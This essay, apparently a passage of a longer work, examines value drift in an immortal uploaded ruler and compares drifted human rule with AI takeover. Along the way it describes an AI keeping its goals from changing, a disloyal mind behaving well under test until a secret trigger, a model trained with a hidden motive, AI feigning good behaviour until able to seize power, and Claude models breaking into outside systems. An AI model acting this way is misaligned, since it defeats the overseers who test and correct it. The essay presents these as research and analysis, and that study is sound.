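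As a rough picture, suppose Agnes's software stores how much she cares about her church as a number, along with a switch that controls whether experience can alter it. Changing the number would change her values at once, and turning off the switch would freeze them. Both edits are equally easy, so we cannot predict whether a ruler's values will drift or stay fixed just from knowing that she can edit her own mind.

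A ruler could also fix some of her motives and leave others open to change. MacAskill imagines someone who chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher, and to keep wanting to. This would fix the person's obedience but leave most of their other values up to the teacher. If the teacher came to believe in holy war, so would the pupil. Even a zealot who is sure that his scripture is true can change his mind about what it requires. Christians have cited the Bible both to defend slavery and to oppose it.

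The goal-preservation argument gives even a careful, consistent agent a reason to keep itself from changing. Everitt and colleagues note that if an AI's goals would change as it learned more, a realistic agent would want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Otherwise, its better-informed future self would work toward things that are wrong by its present goals.

People who are far from fanatical might also want to keep some of their values from changing. In the debate about the immortal emperor, Thane Ruthenis reported already taking steps to avoid any drift away from valuing human flourishing. tsvibt thought this was probably a mistake, because any flourishing that Ruthenis would be happy with on close inspection must include minds that stay open to change.

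MacAskill also expects social pressure. A community might expect its members to make themselves permanently abhor whatever it considers racist or communist. Similarly, if one minister at court made his loyalty to Agnes permanent, the others could look suspicious until they did too. Her bishops might then ask why she had not made her faith permanent as well.

### Whether human nature would still hold a ruler back

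Dearnaley thinks that editing could move humanity as a whole far from its present values. Human values now have a cultural part, which varies a great deal, and a genetic part, which is nearly the same in everyone and changes very slowly. The genetic part limits how far values can drift. A culture can persuade people to admire celibacy or despise comfort for a while, but their children are still born with the usual human desires.

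Genetic engineering, drugs and brain implants could let people edit the inborn tastes and feelings that anchor their values. Dearnaley gives the example of a society that decides, for no good reason, that everybody should love blue cheese. Today the fashion would pass. If people edited their genes to love the cheese, their children would inherit the taste, and it would last until somebody edited the genes again. People could edit their capacity for loyalty or their concern for strangers in the same way.

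Obedient AI would not necessarily prevent value drift. Dearnaley assumes an AI whose goal is whatever people want at the time. It helps them change themselves, then adjusts to what the changed people want and helps them change again. He compares this to a self-driving car with a weathervane on the front and instructions to drive wherever the vane points. People approve of each small change as it comes, but those at the start would be appalled by the final result. Dearnaley guesses that the chance of such an outcome is roughly 50%.

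He also guesses that human values can vary in about a billion independent ways. This number affects a ruler's chance of drifting back to her old values, though not how far she typically drifts after a given number of random edits. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but in three or more dimensions it may never return. With a billion ways to change, a ruler would be very unlikely to recover her old values by luck.

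The argument is about societies, but it may apply more strongly to a single ruler. She could edit even the stable share of her character, which probably depends partly on her genes. The correlation between her early and late values might then fall faster than in the decay model, and her values could move outside the human range. If she alone edited herself, no fellow citizens with different fashions would pull her back.

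Commenters gave Dearnaley several reasons to expect the process to stop. One suggested that people change their values mainly to remove inconsistencies, and would eventually have none left to remove. Another thought that a very intelligent AI would see the danger and find a way to prevent it. Dearnaley accepts that people might make a few improvements and then stop, but he doubts that an AI devoted to the wishes of living people would side with their ancestors.

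In the emperor debate, tsvibt gave a different reply, that few people would want to cut out their own humanity. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 forum post, offers some support. "CEV" stands for *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what someone would want if they were wiser and knew more. The post argues that even brutal rulers have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty, and that much of their cruelty comes from the need to stay in power. A ruler with these attachments would have the same reasons as anyone else to keep them.

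tsvibt's reply works well against a single drastic edit. Gandhi refused the pill that would have made him a murderer, and most rulers would probably refuse one that made them indifferent to everyone they loved. It is weaker against the small pills, because nobody in Dearnaley's story ever decides to stop being human. They decide to like blue cheese, or to sleep better.

The post on Putin concedes that people might diverge radically from one another as they reflect and change themselves. It also argues that rulers' minds must be largely intact, since nobody with a badly broken mind could win and keep such a competitive job. This is reasonable for people still fighting for power, but a ruler whom nobody can overthrow could break her own mind with an edit and keep the job.

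## Methods for holding values fixed, and what they cost

A ruler who feared her values would drift could edit herself, as MacAskill's zealot does, so that nothing would change her mind. She would then have to govern a changing world without learning much from it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes methods that let individual minds go on learning while the institution they serve keeps its original goals. The paper is mainly about newly designed AI systems, but much of it could apply to modified brain emulations.

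Imagine that scanning already works when Agnes Holm takes power in year 0. She rules as an upload from the start, and her engineers store a copy of her mind that day.

### Error correction

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, and hardware faults occasionally flip one of them. The engineers can guard against this by keeping the string on three machines. At regular intervals the machines compare each digit and restore whichever version at least two of them hold. If each machine has an independent chance *p* of corrupting a given digit between checks, the chance that the wrong version wins is

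3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

because any of three pairs of machines could fail together. If *p* is one in a million, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Storing the mind three times instead of once makes errors some 330,000 times rarer.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman link to an estimate of what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. It assumes that computer memory has about 1.5 errors per 100 billion digits per day, and that a daily majority vote among copies of the data corrects them.

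| Copies of each digit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each digit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | The petabyte probably contains a million errors or more |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

The estimate also includes a full set at each of five sites, 25 petabytes in all, because a fire or earthquake can destroy every machine in a building. If each site had a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and engineers replaced it within a day, the chance of never losing all five at once would be 99.96%. A ruler could easily afford to store 25 copies of her own mind, though few governments would keep that many copies of every file.

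These calculations assume that faults strike each copy independently, but Rosenthal (2010) argues in *Bit Preservation* that faults in real storage come in clusters. Researchers who looked for bugs that could destroy data found them in every storage system they studied. At one American supercomputer centre, operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of all data losses over 20 years. A shared cause can cancel most of the benefit of extra copies. If the chance that the same bug corrupts the same digit on all three of Agnes's machines is even one in a billion, the total risk is more than 300 times the three in a trillion calculated above.

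Her engineers could not test the system properly either. Rosenthal calculates that a petabyte has an even chance of lasting a century undamaged only if each bit has an even chance of lasting about 60 million times the age of the universe. If the engineers watched a thousand such systems for a year, they would see a wrong bit in only about five. Storage has improved since 2010, but a target longer than a century makes the test even harder. The best Agnes could do is use different hardware, software and staff at each site, so that one mistake would be less likely to reach them all.

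### Why a perfect record does not protect a mind that learns

Error correction doesn't prevent the changes that come from learning. Each time a courtier praises Agnes for giving an order, some connections in her simulated brain change slightly. The computer calculates the change correctly and saves it in all 25 places. By year 120 she cares about obedience above everything else. The 25 records of her current mind all match, so a majority vote among them would keep her new values.

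The problem would be smaller if Agnes's values were stored in a separate file that learning did not change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think designers might be able to build an AI this way. Human values, however, seem to be spread across the same intuitions and habits of thought that experience alters. Even a separate file would describe Agnes's goals using concepts such as "person" or "church", and her understanding of those concepts could change, as in de Blanc's ontological crises.

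The copy from year 0 stays the same because nobody is running it. Several of the paper's other methods rely on early copies like this one.

### Waking a copy from year 0

When an important or unclear question comes up, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. The copy can have drifted only through what it has just heard. Officials don't need to understand all of Agnes's values, as long as they want what her restored copies would want and ask when they are unsure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that an institution with complicated goals would prefer this arrangement, because supervisors can check more easily whether an official is trying to follow rulings than whether he has absorbed everything Agnes cares about. The arrangement also stops the army and the treasury from developing their own versions of her values,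 but one bad ruling misleads everybody.

In year 800 many of Agnes's subjects live in *braids*, groups of people who pool their memories every night. One member of a braid of sixty kills a man. By the next morning all sixty remember doing it, including the anger beforehand and the regret afterwards. In year 0 Agnes believed that wrongdoers should suffer. Her officials want to know what she would have done, so they wake her stored copy.

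As far as the woken Agnes can tell, she took power this morning. She has never heard of a braid, and her idea of a wrongdoer does not cover this case, because everyone she has met who clearly remembered committing a murder had committed one. A clerk tells her, truthfully, that the sixty joined the braid freely, knowing that they would share in each other's acts. She sees sixty accomplices and wants them all to suffer. If a different clerk had told her, just as truthfully, that fifty-nine people woke up remembering a crime someone else had committed, she would have seen one murderer and fifty-nine victims.

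To reduce this dependence on the clerk, the institution can wake several copies and brief each one differently. The copies can advise on how to brief the others and then discuss the case together. If most of them spare the fifty-nine whatever they hear first, that is fairly good evidence for what Agnes's values imply. If each copy's verdict follows its briefing, Agnes in year 0 had no settled view about braids, and the officials will have to decide for themselves.

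Taking a vote among copies works well against random mistakes. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of eleven will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But copies of one person share her weaknesses, so adding copies can make a mistake more likely. If a misleading argument has a 60% chance of persuading each copy, it will persuade a majority of eleven about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

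### Three signs of drift

When a mind learns about a changed world, some changes in its judgments are appropriate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three signs that a mind has drifted instead:

- The original self stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the later self's wishes contradict them.
- A short but faithful account of the later self's wishes or reasoning would convince a less-informed copy that the later self had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
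- The later self's judgments depend on things that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

An institution can look for broken rules by having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. Assistants could search for accurate summaries that would make an earlier copy object, and the earlier copy could question the later one at length. The paper suggests similar supervision for research, where a copy who spends years on an engineering problem would need approval for each new design from copies who had spent far less time on it. The supervisors might not follow every step, but they could probably stop anything catastrophic. The institution can also compare copies that heard the same arguments in different orders to find judgments that depend on the order.

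Summaries can raise false alarms. Agnes's copy from year 0 would object strongly if it heard only that her prison records had made her go soft on murderers, but it would agree with her if it read the records. Even an accurate summary can leave out whatever would have persuaded the copy. An objection from an early copy is therefore a good reason to investigate but does not prove that the later self has drifted.

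Comparing copies of a ruler who heard the same arguments in different orders can miss drift. The method would work on the two Agneses described earlier, because their disagreement would show that neither had simply learned the truth. But if the same flaw in Agnes's reasoning misleads her whatever the order, her copies will all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Avoiding ideas that might change the ruler's mind

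When the copies keep disagreeing, or the supervisors object to anyone who has thought hard about a question, a cautious institution could forbid further thought about it and choose a safe option, even if it is not the best. In the braid case, it might keep all sixty under supervision and punish nobody. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could also build simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone else away from them. A more fearful institution could stop all work in philosophy, and an even more fearful one could stop technological progress to prevent new dilemmas. Even incoherent values could then survive, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence.

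Complete stagnation is a crude way to hold values fixed, but it might work. The paper's authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. They also think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they admit they cannot identify and exclude every source.

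Agnes's subjects would lose a lot if research stopped. They would go without whatever medicines and comforts it might have brought them. If it stopped before anyone could live away from Earth, they would die out when the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable, in one to two billion years according to the paper.

Banning philosophy while allowing new technology would be difficult, because inventions raise philosophical questions. For example, nobody had to ask who deserves punishment in a braid until somebody invented braids. A censor would also have to recognise a dangerous argument before anyone had worked out what was wrong with it, so the safest policy would be to block almost anything that resembled ethics. Even that would not be enough, because Agnes's prison records changed her mind although they contained no philosophy.

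### Reading values directly

Supervisors could test a digital official in simulated crises, but a disloyal one might behave well until it received a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is too hard for them to solve but whose solution is easy to check. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore also consider inspecting a digital mind's computations for changed goals. In principle, supervisors could do this without hearing the arguments that changed the goals, so their own values would be less likely to drift.

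Tools for doing this exist for AI models, though they are far from reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change in research focus at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The team that studies how models think used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks completely by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less in future, so researchers increasingly need to inspect its *activations*, the numbers inside the network while it works.

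A year earlier, Smith and colleagues had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had suggested that many copies of an advanced AI might one day work out what every part of a large network does. The two teams' decisions don't rule that out, but they suggest it is harder than researchers had hoped.

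One of Anthropic's newer tools translates a language model's activations into ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model turns activations into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

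Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that resembles a search for hidden values. Researchers trained a version of Claude to have a secret motive, which produced dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the paper's tool, but not the training data behind the motive, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the tool. In a separate test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, the tool detected signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never said so.

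That is real progress, but the auditors still missed the motive at least 85% of the time. The explanations also sometimes mention things that are not in the conversation, and producing them takes too much computation for the tool to read every word of a long transcript. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several common methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random settings. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

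Nobody has tried such tools on an upload, because no uploads exist. Even with a perfect tool, Agnes's supervisors would learn only what she cares about now. They would still have to work out whether her earlier self would have approved of the change.

### The people who brief the copy, and the copy herself

A restored copy knows nothing about the previous 800 years except what people tell it. The officials who choose its questions and write its briefings could use Agnes's authority for their own ends. A minister who wanted to abolish braids, for example, could wait for a murder and then send the clerk who talks about accomplices to brief the copy. Rival clerks would help only if they were independent of one another, and the current Agnes probably appoints them all.

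The method may also wrong the copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that frequently resetting minds, and some ways of testing them, would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human. The tests they describe could involve holding thousands of conversations with copies of one person, drugging some of the copies and leaving others in simulated surroundings for years. They don't recommend such tests, but point out that unscrupulous people might run them. They also suggest that designers might be able to create AI minds that would not be harmed by resetting.

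Agnes's mind is human. When her copy wakes in year 800, it learns that the children it remembers seeing that morning are dead, or are strangers several centuries old. It spends a week on the case of the braid and perhaps makes friends with a clerk. Then the technicians delete it, so that the next question can go to a copy with no such experiences. If officials consult her a thousand times, a thousand copies will get the same news. Agnes may have agreed to this in year 0, but any copy might withdraw that consent after waking.

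### Parfit's Russian and the authority of an earlier self

Suppose the copies of Agnes from year 0 agree that all sixty members of the braid should suffer. It is now year 800, and Agnes gave up that sort of punishment centuries ago, so the copies tell her that she has drifted. She controls the army and may see no reason to obey copies whose values are 800 years old.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a smaller conflict of this kind. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can cancel only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and says she should think of him as having ceased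 to exist if he loses them. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to cancel the document.

Normally, anyone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit recognises exceptions for clouded judgment. If a friend promises never to give you cigarettes, your begging for one later may not release the friend, because addiction is affecting your judgment. But the Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife needs a different reason to refuse. She might think she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the man now asking is only his *later self*. On that view he can't release her, because she didn't make the promise to him. Parfit argues only that this view becomes more plausible if a person's survival is a matter of degree, like the survival of a nation.

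The young Russian's plan depends on his wife, who is backed by law, rather than on a promise by his later self. Parfit notes that when someone promises on behalf of "all my later selves", one can plausibly reply that people can bind only their present selves. Agnes could ask a court or her bishops to take the wife's role, but in year 800 she could replace the judges or change the law. AI guards built to enforce the copies' rulings would be harder to overcome, but she would then have surrendered some of her power to those guards and to whoever briefs the copies.

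The wife's side is also easy to take because the young man wanted to help the peasants. If he had been a cruel landlord who made her promise never to free his serfs, and had grown kinder with age, most people would want her to break the promise. An earlier self has no special claim to be right, and in the case of the braid, the Agnes of year 800 is clearly more humane than her earlier self.

### Freezing mistakes or letting drift through

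A strict review of changes in Agnes's values would have kept the mistakes she held in year 0, and a loose one would have allowed her love of obedience. Suppose 100 changes to her values come up for review over 800 years, and her earlier self, if fully informed, would endorse half of them and reject the other half, which count as drift. In the table, which uses invented percentages, a strict review blocks 98% of the drift and 80% of the endorsed changes, while a loose one blocks 40% and 10%.

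| | Cases of drift that get through | Endorsed changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Loose review | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

A stricter review stops more drift but also blocks more learning, and a looser one does the reverse. Reviewers can reduce both mistakes only by getting better at telling drift from learning, for instance by reading full records instead of summaries.

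A panel has some reason to lean towards strictness. Agnes can propose a good change again after the panel rejects it, but drift that gets through may make her want to weaken the panel. However, if the rejected change would have helped the people in her prisons, they can't wait a century for the panel to reconsider it.

Replacing the reviewers as time passes does not avoid the problem. The Agnes of year 700 would know all about braids and could judge the case easily, but she may have drifted herself. The institution could instead use a chain, in which a copy from year 100 answers to the copy from year 0, a copy from year 200 answers to the copy from year 100, and so on. Each copy would understand the next fairly well. But each might accept a small change for the worse, as Gandhi did with each pill, and after eight links the changes could add up to a large one.

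### A fixed procedure for changing values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as moral reflection or democratic voting. The institution would fix how its values may change but leave many of the values open. Some constitutions already work roughly like this. Germany's allows parliament to amend most articles by a two-thirds majority, but forbids changes to a few principles, including human dignity.

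For Agnes, the procedure might look like this:

1. She writes down the change she wants to make and her reasons for it.
2. Advocates on both sides brief separate groups of copies from year 0, who can ask for any records they want.
3. If every group approves, the change takes effect for 50 years.
4. New groups then look at the results and decide whether to keep it.

Her change of mind about punishment would probably pass, because the copies could read the prison records. Her love of obedience would probably fail, because the copies would be horrified to learn how she acquired it. The mathematical structures she cares about in year 210 would also fail, because no advocate could explain them to a mind from year 0. Rejecting them would save her subjects' farmland, but it would block an improvement if the structures do matter.

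Rulers can fix their values gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe rulers who first make society stable in other ways, then reflect on their values for hundreds of years, settling each question only when they become confident about it. This makes them less likely to fix a hasty opinion permanently, but it also gives their values more time to drift before they fix them.

Even a well-designed procedure would contain some of Agnes's original mistakes, because in year 0 she decides what counts as a good reason to change her mind. If she trusted only her bishop then, she might let him brief every group of copies, and her values would follow his. The procedure also tests only whether Agnes would approve of a change, and her subjects might disagree with every version of her. Democratic voting would give them a say, and the prisoners' families might have forced her to look at the prison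 records long before year 40.

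## Drifted human rule compared with rule by a misaligned AI

Even a careful procedure for protecting a ruler's values would let some drift through and block some improvements. Anyone who prefers a human ruler to a misaligned AI should therefore compare the AI with a ruler whose values will probably change. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson instead compares the two as they would be on the day they took power, and he leans towards AI takeover as the lesser evil.

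### How a takeover selects for bad values

Davidson first compares an ordinary person with an ordinary AI system, and expects the AI to behave better. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. People still often benefit from being selfish, because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day. An AI company can monitor its systems constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

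But an ordinary person would not seize the world, and perhaps an ordinary AI wouldn't either, so a takeover is evidence of bad values in whoever carries it out. An AI that takes over probably lacks the values its makers intended, and a person who does so is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous.

This selection does more damage in the group whose members vary more. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each human and AI has a score for how well they would treat the world. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because nobody knows what future systems will care about. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, about 2% of the humans and 16% of the AIs would seize it. Those humans would average −2.4 and those AIs −3.6, so the AIs who took power would be worse rulers even though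 AIs are better on average.

Davidson then partly withdraws this argument. Whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom than on what they would do with the power. A kind AI with no respect for rules might take over to improve things. Suppose the same shares of humans and AIs seize power, but those who do are the ones with the least respect for rules, and this respect has a correlation of only .3 with the scores above. The AI rulers then average −0.4 and the human rulers −0.7, which reverses the order. If callousness and rule-breaking correlate more strongly in people, at .6, the human rulers average −1.4. Nobody has measured either correlation in the people or AIs that might seize power.

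The note also gives reasons to fear human rulers in particular. People can be sadistic or vengeful, traits that AI companies try not to encourage in their models. A very intelligent AI should also make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice. But much human cruelty is a means to an end, and a completely secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have less use for it.

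Davidson's comparison gives each ruler one score for how well they would use the whole future, which assumes that their values stay stable. Davidson discusses changes in values mainly to answer a worry about AI. People a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and later learning undermined that view, so an AI that learned far more might also end up with strange values. Davidson replies that human rulers would keep learning too. This makes the AI look less exceptional, but Davidson does not lower the human ruler's score to account for it.

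### Replies to Davidson

Much of the forum discussion of Davidson's Forethought note is about how hard it is to give an AI good values. One participant thought Davidson was right if this is easy but not if it is hard, and expected it to get harder as companies relied more on training that rewards results. Another argued that good behaviour in training reveals little about an AI's values, because a clever enough AI would behave well whatever it wanted, until it had a chance to take over. Davidson partly anticipates this, warning that training on automated tasks might produce drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with those drives could use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

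A more hopeful reply was that efforts to align AI matter most when they could narrowly succeed or narrowly fail, so the useful comparison would be between those two outcomes. An AI that people narrowly failed to align would probably keep some human values.

Some participants also argued that a human ruler is less likely to cause extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause it without caring either way. As long as people survive under a tyrant, things can still improve. Others replied that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he depended on it, and might have killed nearly everybody if he could have replaced them with machines he preferred.

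Distance might also protect people. One participant pointed out that few people have strong wishes about other galaxies, so a dictator might make life terrible nearby and leave the rest of the universe alone. Another replied that many people have strong and ugly opinions about how everyone should live. A second reply was that a ruler who wanted to live for as long as physics allows would have a reason to seize distant matter and save its energy for himself. This applies especially to rulers who stop ageing, because a mortal ruler has little use for energy in a trillion years.

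Life extension, uploading and enhancement could each remove something that makes a human ruler safer than an AI. One list of Stalin's advantages over an AI included that he had to sleep, had only one body, wanted other people's love and would eventually die. Someone else pointed out that a ruler with powerful AI might not need sleep or die. Another participant imagined a technology billionaire ruling space through a brain implant, and asked whether the resulting mind would want things that were good, bad or just weird.

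### Why similar goals can lead to different futures

Davidson's scores suggest that a slightly worse ruler produces a slightly worse future. People who believe in value fragility expect a far greater loss. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, describes three of Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples. If an all-powerful agent shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might repeat one perfect experience for ever. If it didn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. If it didn't care about consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it.

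The main argument for fragility comes from *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people aim for it. In the version called *extremal Goodhart*, two goals agree about all the ordinary options but disagree in the much larger set of options that a powerful agent can search. The option that is best by the wrong goal may then be no better than a random arrangement of matter by the right goal.

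For example, suppose Agnes Holm wants healthy patients and her minister wants as many thank-yous as possible. Spending *x* on clinics produces 100√*x* thank-yous from patients, so each extra unit of money adds fewer than the last. A machine that repeats "thank you" produces one for each unit spent on it. With a budget of *R*, the minister chooses *x* to maximise

100√*x* + (*R* − *x*)

Clinics are the better way for him to get thanks until he has spent 2,500 on them, and then the machines are better. Agnes would spend any budget entirely on clinics. The table assumes that patients' health also rises with the square root of clinic spending.

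| Budget | Minister's spending on clinics | Patients' health compared with Agnes's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.2% |

An auditor who saw only budgets up to 2,500 could not tell Agnes and the minister apart. At larger budgets, the patients keep their clinics but lose almost everything else the money could have done for them, and they would lose the clinics too if the machines needed the land.

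Imperfect agreement between two goals does not always cause a collapse like this. If the goals had a correlation of .9 across all possible options, and scores followed a bell curve, choosing by the wrong goal would still achieve about 90% of the gain available from the right one, however many options the agent searched. The fragility argument works only if the correlation breaks down among extreme options. Carlsmith says we need a much better explanation of when and why that happens.

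The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values, which is a bigger change than it sounds. She compares his argument to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, so an AI that learned values from many examples might also make only small errors. Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a goal that is very close to human values but would be catastrophic. She doubts, for instance, that a slightly different idea of justice would ruin everything.

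Grace's comparison of values to a face suggests that drift in a human ruler would be most dangerous when it removes a value entirely. If Agnes gradually came to care a little more about order and a little less about art, the change would be like giving the face a slightly longer nose. The ruler who permanently switched off his empathy made a change more like removing the nose. Ordinary ageing and experience probably cause more small shifts than losses of whole values, but self-modification makes such losses much easier.

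### Carlsmith's extension to other people and later selves

The fragility argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of one perfect moment, or with life inside a machine that provides pleasant illusions. If they still thought so after careful reflection, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about exactly which kind. If tiny differences destroyed all value, each would regard a universe full of the other's favourite pleasure as a waste. Selfish people can want different futures even without a philosophical disagreement, because each wants good things for themselves.

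The same argument applies to one person at two different times. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion may slightly change someone's values. If slightly different values ruin the future, people can trust only their present selves with unlimited power, and not even their own later selves.

Carlsmith finds this position unappealing and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He presents it to show where some common assumptions about AI risk could lead. If the strict version of fragility were true, Agnes would lose nearly everything of value by her own original standards soon after she took power. But her subjects would already have lost nearly everything by theirs, because her values never exactly matched theirs. For them, her rule would have had almost no advantage over rule by a misaligned AI, even before her values drifted.

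A milder version creates a different problem for supporters of human rule. If people can live well under a ruler with somewhat different values, they may also be able to live well under an AI whose values are somewhat wrong. Grace says human values cover a region rather than a single point, since different people, and perhaps even the same person, could reach different conclusions after reflection. An AI with values inside that region would be no worse than an unfamiliar human ruler. Human rule has a large advantage only if AI values differ from human values by much more than humans' values differ from one another.

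Carlsmith has doubts about his own extension. He does not think the extremal Goodhart argument proves that values must be exactly right, and he thinks a great many people would create futures far better than a universe full of paperclips. People's selfish wishes might also be easy to satisfy. Once a ruler had every palace he wanted, his concern for other people might determine how he used everything else. Carlsmith asks whether designers could give AI systems wishes that are equally easy to satisfy, which would also reduce the danger from AI.

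He also suggests that much of the problem is the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and other limits stop any one of them from rearranging the world. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that if everyone with different values were a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, yet it doesn't seem to be. This is a good reply where people share power, but it is much less reassuring about a dictator, who would not face the limits that a new citizen does.

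Having several powerful rulers would not be enough to ensure a good future. Carlsmith points out that if one AI wanted staples and another wanted drawing pins, their competition might produce a universe full of both. People who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, though they don't need all the power.

### Hanson on distant descendants

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about AI values compared with human change. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want in new conditions, so the AI systems people start today will want unpredictable things once they are powerful, and most of those things will lead them to kill everyone.

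Hanson objects that this "proves way too much", because culture and natural selection also change human beings. By the same reasoning, changed human descendants would have unpredictable values, become far more powerful than unchanged people, and kill them. He doubts that the original argument holds in either case. Past training might allow some predictions about later behaviour, joy might be common among possible minds, and people might keep influencing AI for a long time.

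Hanson answers the objection that AI would change faster by saying that human culture may also change quickly. He also sees no reason to care about clock time, and thinks the number of events that minds live through matters more. But people ruled by an upload who runs much faster than they do would have good reason to care about clock time, since they might still be alive after thousands of years of experience have changed her.

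In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz presents a debate about how far human values could drift. "Katja" suggests that people's practical aims change a great deal while a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, changes little. She adds that AI could have any values, but human biology may limit what people can want. "Robin" replies that anthropology shows that people are very flexible, and that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now.

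Commenters on the forum copy of Hanson's essay disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted modern tastes. Falk Lieder thought a love of ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave people a rough detector for nourishing food and ice cream sets it off. Erich Grunewald answered that the same method would never have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Both could be right. Because Agnes started out human, we might be able to make good guesses about her appetites for centuries, but hardly any about what she will consider sacred.

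In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about humans more seriously than his optimism about AI. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble people because they will do people's jobs and obey their laws. Carlsmith thinks this needs much more argument, since an AI system can do a job well without sharing its employer's values, and laws may not constrain AI systems that hold most of the power.

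Carlsmith suggests judging changes in human values since ancient Greece by whether the Greeks themselves would have approved after careful reflection. People today are glad the Greeks did not fix everyone's values permanently, but this is a poor test because almost any population would be glad that nobody had prevented its own values, even one devoted to causing as much suffering as possible. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, keeping it for ever would have been a mistake by his own standards, and its abolition was an endorsed change.

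Hanson denies that reason caused most of history's changes in values. If he is right, much of that history was drift, and further drift could lead to human societies that people today would find worthless. Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try to control changes in human values too. He finds this conclusion uncomfortable because such control can easily become tyranny. The risk of human drift would not be a reason to worry less about AI.

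A ruler's starting values matter even if both kinds of ruler would eventually want something strange. A human ruler who drifted for 5,000 years could leave many generations reasonably happy along the way, while a misaligned AI might kill everyone in its first year. Katja's point about biology also suggests that human values would change more slowly at first, but that protection would be weaker for Agnes once she had uploaded and begun to edit herself.

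### How alien a misaligned AI would be

Nobody has observed an AI that took over the world, so the best evidence comes from smaller failures. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them.

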